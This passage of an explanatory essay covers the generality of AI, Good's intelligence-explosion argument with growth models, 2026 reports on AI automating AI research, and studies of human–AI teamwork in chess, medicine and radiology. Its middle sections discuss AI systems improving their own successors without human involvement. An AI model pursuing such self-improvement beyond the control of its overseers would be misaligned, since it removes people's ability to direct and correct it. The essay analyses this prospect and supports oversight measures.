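A common factor also describes how test-takers differ from each other, not the range of work they can do. If every model scored 100% on every test, the scores would not differ and the factor would vanish, although the models would be more capable than ever. G can therefore fall even as machines become able to do a wider range of work, which is the sense of "general" that matters here.

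Krakauer's last argument is that intelligence belongs to the individual and their tools together, so a pure general factor is no longer well defined. Krakauer compares testing a model without the code interpreter and search engine it normally uses to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write. Human brains have changed little in the last 50,000 years, but language, mathematics and writing have transformed what people can do.

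The evidence supports measuring an unaided person separately from a person with tools, and a model alone separately from a model with a computer. But a tester can still compare candidates by giving them all the same laptop and seeing who does better, or by giving them all an unfamiliar program and seeing who masters it first. Accounting for tools means specifying the test conditions, which good testers have to do anyway.

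### Words and predictions

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about terminology. LeCun tells Manyika that machines will without question become as intelligent as people in all domains, and introduces his objection to "AGI" as "a question of vocabulary". Hassabis accepts that finite systems have to specialise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reduces the reasonable version of LeCun's position to a preference for "human-level AI" over "AGI". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that the name of a field's main goal affects what people try to build, and they may be right. But people who disagree about whether human intelligence is general can still expect the same machines.

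LeCun and Hassabis disagree about the route to AGI. LeCun calls people who expect AGI within a year or two delusional, and thinks language models will not lead to it. Hassabis was also cautious at the start of 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him saying current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Later that year he thought it possible within five years.

One of LeCun's arguments against language models makes a prediction that the results of 2026 can test. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token, and can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

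(1 − e)^n

If e is one in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 is far longer than 10,000 tokens, and several independently written proof checkers accepted it. The formula fails here because a model with a proof checker can find and correct its mistakes. LeCun does not count a language model combined with search and checking as a pure language model, which is fair. But his prediction then covers only pure language models, and developers now use other systems for hard problems.

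The disagreement about specialists also affects how companies should spend their money. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a company that splits a fixed budget between a protein model and a laundry robot will get better results than one that spends the same amount on a single system for both. If tasks share enough structure, the single system should do better, or at least come close enough that most customers won't pay for two.

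The most consequential question is whether a gain in one ability brings gains in others that nobody trained for. In 2025, models did well on Olympiad problems but poorly on freelance projects, which suggests a bundle of skills more than a single capacity. Benchmark scores rise together, but they would do so even if the skills were separate, because developers train for many of those benchmarks at once. Better evidence would come from tasks that no developer had prepared for, such as a newly invented board game or the accounts of a badly run charity. If each advance in mathematics also made models better at those tasks, machines could quickly overtake people in many kinds of work. Otherwise, developers would have to find the data and training method for each kind of work separately, as Figure did for making beds.

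## Machines that design better machines

Finding the data and training method for each kind of work is intellectual work, so a machine might learn to do it. This is the strongest reason to think that AI differs in kind from earlier tools. A telescope or a crane can't help design a better one. A machine that was good at all intellectual work could design its own successor, which could then do the same.

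### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He needed only a few sentences. With one unspoken step added (the fourth), it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
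2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one still, and so on.
6. Therefore there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

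Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

The fourth step assumes that the machine has resources comparable to those of its designers, who may have had thousands of colleagues and several data centres. A defender of the argument can add that assumption explicitly. A more serious problem is that the last step doesn't follow from the one before. If the first redesign is 10% better than the original, the second 5% better than the first, the third 2.5% better than the second, and so on, the improvements never end, but no machine in the series is more than 22% better than the original.

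Good's condition was also stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was excellent at AI research could start the same process even if it was hopeless at writing novels. The process could therefore begin well before anyone builds an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought such a machine would probably be built before 2000, but he was wrong.

### When improvement speeds up

Whether the process explodes depends on how the pace of improvement changes as the technology gets better. A simple model is

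dA/dt = cA^r

where A is the level of AI technology, t is time and c sets the starting pace. The exponent r determines what happens next. Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, so that A initially grows at 10% a year whatever the value of r. The solutions for three values of r are:

- r = 0.5: A = (1 + 0.05t)²
- r = 1: A = e^(0.1t)
- r = 2: A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

The number of years each doubling takes is then:

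| | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 | 23.4 |
| r = 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| r = 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.6 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. When r equals 1, A grows like money at a fixed interest rate. When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At r = 1.1 and the same starting pace, they would take 100 years. In practice, growth would accelerate only until something outside the equation, such as the supply of electricity, limited it.

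In practice, r combines two opposing effects. Better AI can do more research, which makes the next improvement easier to find. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, which makes the next one harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates the two effects with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

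Here δ is a constant and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and R grows in proportion to A^η. The exponent in the first equation is then

r = 1 + λη − β

If λ is 0.5 and η is 1, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.1 and an explosion, while a β of 0.6 gives r = 0.9 and a slowdown. For an ordinary tool, η is zero. A better telescope, for example, does almost nothing to help its makers design the next one. With a fixed number of telescope makers, r is therefore 1 − β, which is below 1.

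### Lathes and chips

Some older tools helped to make their successors. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut screws by moving a cutting tool along a turning rod. A master screw inside the lathe controlled the movement, so each new screw had the master's errors and a few new ones. Machinists made better lathes by measuring these errors and correcting for them, since copying alone would have made each generation slightly worse.

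Joseph Whitworth, who had worked for Maudslay, promoted a similar trick for flat surfaces. Two metal plates can fit together perfectly even though one bulges and the other is hollow, but if each of three plates fits both of the others, all three must be flat. A worker coats one plate with dye, rubs it against another, scrapes off the high spots that pick up the dye, and repeats this with every pair. The finished plates can be flatter than any tool used in the process, and machine builders used them to make more accurate lathes. The machines did much of the cutting, but people devised the method for exceeding the machines' accuracy, designed the new machines, and did a lot of scraping.

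Computers now do much of the work of designing chips. Intel's 4004 processor of 1971 had 2,300 transistors, and people drew its layout by hand. The largest chips now have more than 100 billion, so software has to place the components, route the wires and check that signals arrive on time. Each generation of chips makes computers faster, and engineers use those computers to design the next generation. Engineers still decide what a chip is for, how to divide the work among its parts, and what to test.

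This loop has run for half a century without an explosion. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate because companies kept hiring more researchers. Density doubled about 21 times while the research effort grew 18-fold, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if researchers didn't duplicate each other's work. With a fixed number of researchers, r would therefore have been about 0.8, even with the help of computers.

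AI has also helped improve itself in this limited way. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on the company's Gemini models, found faster code for one step in training Gemini, which cut the total training time by about 1%. People had chosen the step and defined what counted as better.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of such work. Some observers see the early stages of Good's loop. Others compare it to replacing machine code with modern programming languages, or paper with spreadsheets. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the improvement would continue without people. Lathes and chips would stop improving, so a loop in which AI kept improving without people would be new.

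### AI research in 2026

AI could not do this in 2026, judging by the companies' own reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the company's agents wrote.

Agents were nevertheless doing much of the work in between. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. Several teams that held sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

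A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measured how often agents finished tasks without help. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of only 25% on code for serving models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the chances were independent, an agent would finish both only about 20% of the time. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so a change in the success rate partly reflects what they are willing to try.

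Anthropic's figures rose even faster. The company reported that AI did 26% of its internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

None of this shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculates that coding agents alone had at least doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some colleagues disagree with the result.

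METR staff also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR takes no payment for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

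The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up in model improvement at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

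That 80% matters most for Good's argument, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that r is above 1. A tool that made every researcher more productive once and then stopped improving could double the pace, which would then level off. Showing that r exceeds 1 would require a growth rate that keeps rising as the models improve, without extra chips or staff. The index makes this harder to judge because its points are not a natural unit. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the same progress has an r of 1 when measured by A and 0 when measured by its logarithm.

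### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Capabilities improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose that two-fifths of the earlier progress came from larger runs and three-fifths from algorithms. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

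Researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that human labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. After several months at the faster pace, the remaining ideas are also harder to find, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report their own speed-up as about twelvefold.

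The two figures agree surprisingly well, but neither is reliable. The first depends on the square root, and the second on people's judgement of their own productivity. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

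The square root is also a reason to doubt an explosion. Under the same assumption, making researchers 12 times faster makes algorithmic progress only about 3.5 times faster, and each further gain in labour adds less unless the supply of chips also grows.

### The September 2026 statement

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

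GovAI's statement *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. A company can run many copies of an AI system in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and those systems would help build better successors. The statement also cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

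The paper doesn't treat this outcome as certain. According to Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, it acknowledges obstacles including limited computing power, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs. It calls on governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to develop ways of slowing the process if necessary. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop similar tools.

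The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who co-wrote the statement, had already estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026, *Automating AI Research*).

A workforce of millions would speed up research by less than its size suggests. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), a thousand times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast, because many of them work on the same ideas. They would still make more than two and a half years of progress in a month, provided nothing else slowed them down.

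### What could slow the loop

Chips are the most obvious constraint. The millions of copies would need chips to run on, and a chip running an AI researcher can't be used for experiments. According to OpenAI's September report, the company restricted where staff could run its Astra models in August, and the computing power staff used for reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips.

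But better software can get more research out of the same chips, so a fixed supply doesn't by itself rule out an explosion. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI improves chip design or helps manufacture more chips. A software improvement can spread to every data centre in a day, but a new chip factory takes years to build.

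Tadepalli's model tests whether the software loop could be enough with a fixed number of chips and people. For that, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip has to get through more of the tasks that AI can already do. If AI could do half the tasks at unlimited speed, people could concentrate on the other half, and total research would rise by a factor of about six at most. If AI could do 90%, the maximum would be about 370. These limits assume unlimited speed, so they matter little if the available chips can run only a few hundred AI researchers.

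Tadepalli estimates how much each of these two quantities grows when cumulative research effort doubles. An explosion requires both to more than double, which corresponds to returns above 1. In the simplest case, the return for efficiency is λη/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. The estimates are:

| | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for capability (the share of tasks AI can do) | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
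| Returns for efficiency (research per chip) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

In simulations that varied all the uncertain numbers, an explosion occurred 49% of the time, a figure that largely reflects how little is known about those numbers. Almost half of the uncertainty came from the rate of efficiency progress, on which published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

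The model also leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, and an experiment can take longer than the thinking behind it. Suppose a researcher spends four days designing a test and writing the code, then waits six days for the result. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from ten days to 6.4, and research goes only 1.6 times as fast. Cotra's square root would give a factor of 3.2 for the same improvement. Which estimate is closer depends on how far extra thought can replace experiments. A researcher with ten times as long to think could choose tests more carefully, run smaller ones or find the bug before the run starts. But some effects appear only in large models, so researchers have to train a large model to see them.

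Ideas in AI research do run out. Tadepalli says developers have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data. METR's findings offer some evidence that this isn't yet a serious obstacle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises them as showing no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a year is a short time to notice diminishing returns, and a steady pace can hide them. Chip designers kept up a steady pace for decades even though each doubling took more people.

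Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to be gradual, in AI research as in other work. In their view, each time AI takes over a task, people move to the tasks it can't do, and those tasks determine how fast the work progresses. OpenAI's September report describes much the same process, in which the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

Gradual automation can still be fast. In the table above, growth with r = 2 is smooth, and A rises by 11% in the first year, compared with 10.5% when r = 1. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% was gradual, with no single decisive day, but it took only five months. The rise doesn't show how long the remaining 74% will take, because the easiest work tends to be automated first.

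Much of what remains also lacks the quick, checkable results that suit current training methods. A research director with 50 promising ideas and enough chips to test three properly may wait months to learn whether she chose well, and she will never learn how most of the others would have turned out.

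## People working with machines: extension or replacement

A research director who picks three of an AI's 50 ideas to test still contributes to the research, as long as she picks better than the AI would have. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep contributing in ways like this. They think most comparisons between AI and people are badly designed because the people aren't allowed to use AI.

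### Human ability and its tools

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability "is not constrained by biology". Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, so the difference must come from knowledge, tools and technology. In this sense modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes its users more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it is not useful to call AI more intelligent than people who use it.

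The history is hard to dispute, but the conclusion also requires that the person add something to what the AI can do alone. Someone with a pocket calculator is no better at multiplication than the calculator. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the same is true of chess, where a person can hardly do better than accept the program's moves. They attribute this to the slowness of human thought, which they consider irrelevant in most work. Where a job needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast parts, and people keep control of the whole.

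Some philosophers go further and count certain tools as parts of the mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up. For this to hold, they say, Otto must have the notebook at hand, consult it easily and trust it automatically, and perhaps he must also have consciously accepted the entry at some point.

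The main objection, from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that something can be closely connected to a mind without being part of it. They add that human memory has features that no notebook shares, such as recalling the start and end of a list better than the middle. Clark and Chalmers can reply that these details don't matter if the notebook plays the same role as memory. But they then have to explain how similar the two roles must be, because a loose standard would imply that anyone with a telephone directory knows every number in it.

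An AI agent meets their conditions less well than Otto's notebook does, because it produces answers that its user has never seen, let alone accepted. Even if an agent did count as part of its user's mind, it may be able to finish its task without the user, whereas Otto's notebook can't get to the museum without Otto.

In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Gardels (2026) reports that the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles describes people and computers as "cognitive assemblages" that share thinking and decisions. This is a fair description of a stock exchange, but it leaves out how much the traders contribute.

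### Who does the directing

Engines replaced muscles and telescopes sharpened sight, but a person still decided where to drive and what to look at. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) expects the same of AI. He compares office workers to crane operators, who control a machine that does the heavy lifting. He also compares them to sailors. The people in a rowing boat both power and steer it, but when engines began to supply the power, specialised crews took over steering and navigation.

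Narayanan's example from current work is software. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test, maintain and take responsibility for the result. He estimates that writing the code is about a third of the work. If so, an AI that wrote all the code instantly would make an engineer at most 1.5 times as productive, assuming the other two parts stayed the same, though he thinks they are expanding.

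Critics reply that an AI agent can take over the operator's job too. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, has yet to hear any reason why AI couldn't do a given human task, "including manage other AIs". If AI fails at a task now, a developer can pay people to record themselves doing it and train the next model on the recordings. Figure's tests in rented homes suggest this works to some extent. The ship comparison also supports the critics, because steering is a task like any other, and ships have had automatic pilots since the 1920s.

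Directing a machine means choosing both an aim and how to reach it. In chess, the rules fix the aim, so the player has nothing left to contribute once a program chooses better moves. But someone commissioning a house knows things about her own wishes that no machine can know until she expresses them, so she improves the design even if she can't draw. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. The architect's role is less secure than the client's, because the architect also has to find out what the client wants, and an AI might become better at asking her.

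The test is whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone, but researchers have often used an easier one. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) points out that many studies show only that people with AI beat people without it. If the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can pass that test by copying its answers, and it is then unclear why a person should be involved at all, except for legal or ethical reasons.

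### Chess teams

Chess players have tried working with machines for longer than most professionals have. In 1998, a year after losing to the IBM computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both men could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. The programs prevented simple oversights on both sides, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

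In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov attributed their success to a better method of working with the programs. The amateurs knew which program to trust in which kind of position, and where to make it look deeper. At the time, a person working with a computer clearly played better than a computer alone.

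The advantage shrank as the programs improved. Kevin Kelly, who doubts that any AI will surpass people in every dimension, reported that in a 2014 tournament open to all comers, mixed teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42. Those totals are weak evidence without the number of games each side played, but they suggest that people could still help. The essayist oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says people stopped contributing around 2013, slightly earlier than that result suggests. There was probably no clear turning point. By 2025 even Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that the human partner added almost nothing.

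In correspondence chess, players may use programs and take days over a move, and nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw. A person therefore hardly ever helps one program beat another. This may be partly because good play by both sides leads to a draw, in which case a small human contribution would not show in the results.

### Experiments on joint performance

Chess is only one task, with a fixed aim and an unusually strong machine. For a wider view, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks included detecting fake reviews, classifying images and writing text. To compare them, the researchers used Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

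g = (M₁ − M₂) / s

where M₁ is the average score of people working with AI, M₂ is the average score of whatever they are compared with, and s is the typical spread of individual scores.

| Joint result compared with | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
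| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. AI helped people, but on average, using either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, would have worked better still. The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 measurements and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and choosing was statistically significant.

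A person can make the AI's answers worse by overruling correct ones, and fails to make them better by accepting wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share w of its right ones. The joint accuracy is then

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

This exceeds a only if

c/w > a/(1 − a)

To improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time, a person has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and 99 at 99%. The better the machine gets, the more reliably a person has to recognise its mistakes to be useful, which is roughly what happened in chess.

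In an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate at each. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, barely better than chance, and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. They must have changed at least one in 18 of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment.

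This explanation is plausible, but the experiments may make people look worse than they are. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis. The typical study gave participants about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on their answers, so they could not learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the papers included feedback. Joint results tended to be better in those papers (g = +0.12, compared with −0.17 in the papers without feedback), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

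The difference was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it was +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). An explanation can make a wrong answer look convincing, and feedback lets people find out which explanations to believe. However, this compares different studies, none of which varied the feedback itself. Berger and colleagues could follow individuals over time in three studies. In those, people learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, at least when they had useful signals to learn from. Such learning would bring them up to the AI's level, but to do better than the AI they would also have to spot its mistakes.

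It may work better for people to make their judgements without seeing the AI's answer, and to combine the two afterwards. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models tend to make different mistakes.

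Even a less accurate doctor can help in this way. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, a doctor is right 70% of the time, and they decide a yes-or-no diagnosis by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 86% of the time. If the two models always make the same mistakes, they outvote the doctor whenever she disagrees, and accuracy stays at 80%. The models in the study were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the benefit may have changed. But a person whose mistakes differ from the machine's can still improve the combined accuracy.

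People who consult an AI can also do much worse than the AI would alone. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Given the full descriptions, the language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would at home. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The comparison with the models alone is artificial, though, because a real patient has to describe the symptoms to somebody.

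Experiments of this kind also leave out classic tools such as the telescope. Vaccaro and colleagues included only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, but a telescope can't do astronomy alone, and an astronomer can't see a distant galaxy without one. The experiments also rarely divided the work sensibly. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance, and their average g of +0.22 was too uncertain to show a benefit.

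### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because he thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. He has since withdrawn the prediction.

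One hospital may not be typical, but the national figures are similar. Deena Mousa (2025) reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, which suggests that employers don't expect to replace radiologists soon.

Hinton was wrong about what machines could do by 2021 as well as about jobs. Even in 2026, AI had beaten radiologists only at narrow tasks. In his lecture slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan suggests that the continued growth in radiology jobs doesn't seem to come from any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI, and that "maybe jobs aren't mere bundles of tasks". The first claim goes too far, since radiologists still did better than general-purpose models on difficult cases in 2026. But he is right that accuracy alone doesn't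 explain the growth.

Besides reading scans, radiologists choose which scan a patient needs, supervise it, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Mousa cites a study in which they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, each radiologist could handle 1.22 times as many patients, and if AI eliminated it, 1.56 times as many. In either case, the number of radiologists would fall only if demand grew by a smaller factor.

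Demand tends to grow when a service becomes faster and cheaper. A doctor who can get a scan result within an hour will order scans that would have been pointless if the result took a week. Narayanan gives this as one reason for the growth in radiologists' jobs. He makes the same argument about cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. That growth lasted for decades, but the number of American tellers has fallen by more than a third since about 2010, as customers moved to banking on their phones.

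Liability is another reason to keep a radiologist. If an AI misses a tumour, the patient's family will want to know who is responsible, and regulators and insurers generally expect a doctor to sign the report. Radiologists could therefore keep their jobs even if they added nothing to the diagnosis, so rising employment doesn't show that radiologists and AI together diagnose better than AI alone.

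Direct evidence on whether working with AI improves people's judgment is mixed. In a 2023 working paper, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and treated them as independent of their own judgments although both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign each case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

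In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI rated each mammogram in one group for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI group had 29% more cancers detected with 44% fewer readings, according to results published in 2025. This is strong evidence that AI can extend what radiologists can do. The trial can't show whether the radiologists were still necessary, because it had no group in which the AI worked alone.

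Working with AI may also weaken the skills that make a person useful. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. Narayanan worries about the same effect in his own work. He advises people to master a task before using AI for it, and spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and subjects.

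### Working horses

A horse pulling a plough also worked with a tool, and for most of the nineteenth century new machines increased the demand for horses. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still hauled goods to and from the stations. The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and about 26 million around 1915. Lorries and tractors then took over the short journeys and the farm work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

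Britain had a similar experience. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark writes that the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after the steam engine came into use. By 1924 there were fewer than 2 million. Clark adds that there was always a wage at which all those horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

People could face the same problem if AI were better and cheaper at everything. Suppose an AI can do in one hour the consultations that take a human adviser ten. If running the AI costs $20 an hour, the adviser can charge no more than $2 an hour, unless customers prefer a person. If chips are so scarce that using the AI for other work would bring in $2,000 an hour, the adviser can charge up to $200. So people can still find work when machines are better at every task, as economists say, because the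 machines may be used for more valuable work, but the jobs left for people may not pay enough to live on.

The comparison with horses also fails in other ways. Horses could do only a few jobs and couldn't retrain for others. Their owners decided how many to breed and sold the ones they no longer needed. People can own shares in the machines, vote to tax them, and refuse to buy from a company that has no staff. Most work is also done for people, so their preferences matter. Many people still watch Magnus Carlsen play chess, although a program on a phone can beat him. Horse numbers have partly recovered for the same reason. The United States had more than 6 million horses in 2023, mostly for recreation, racing and shows.

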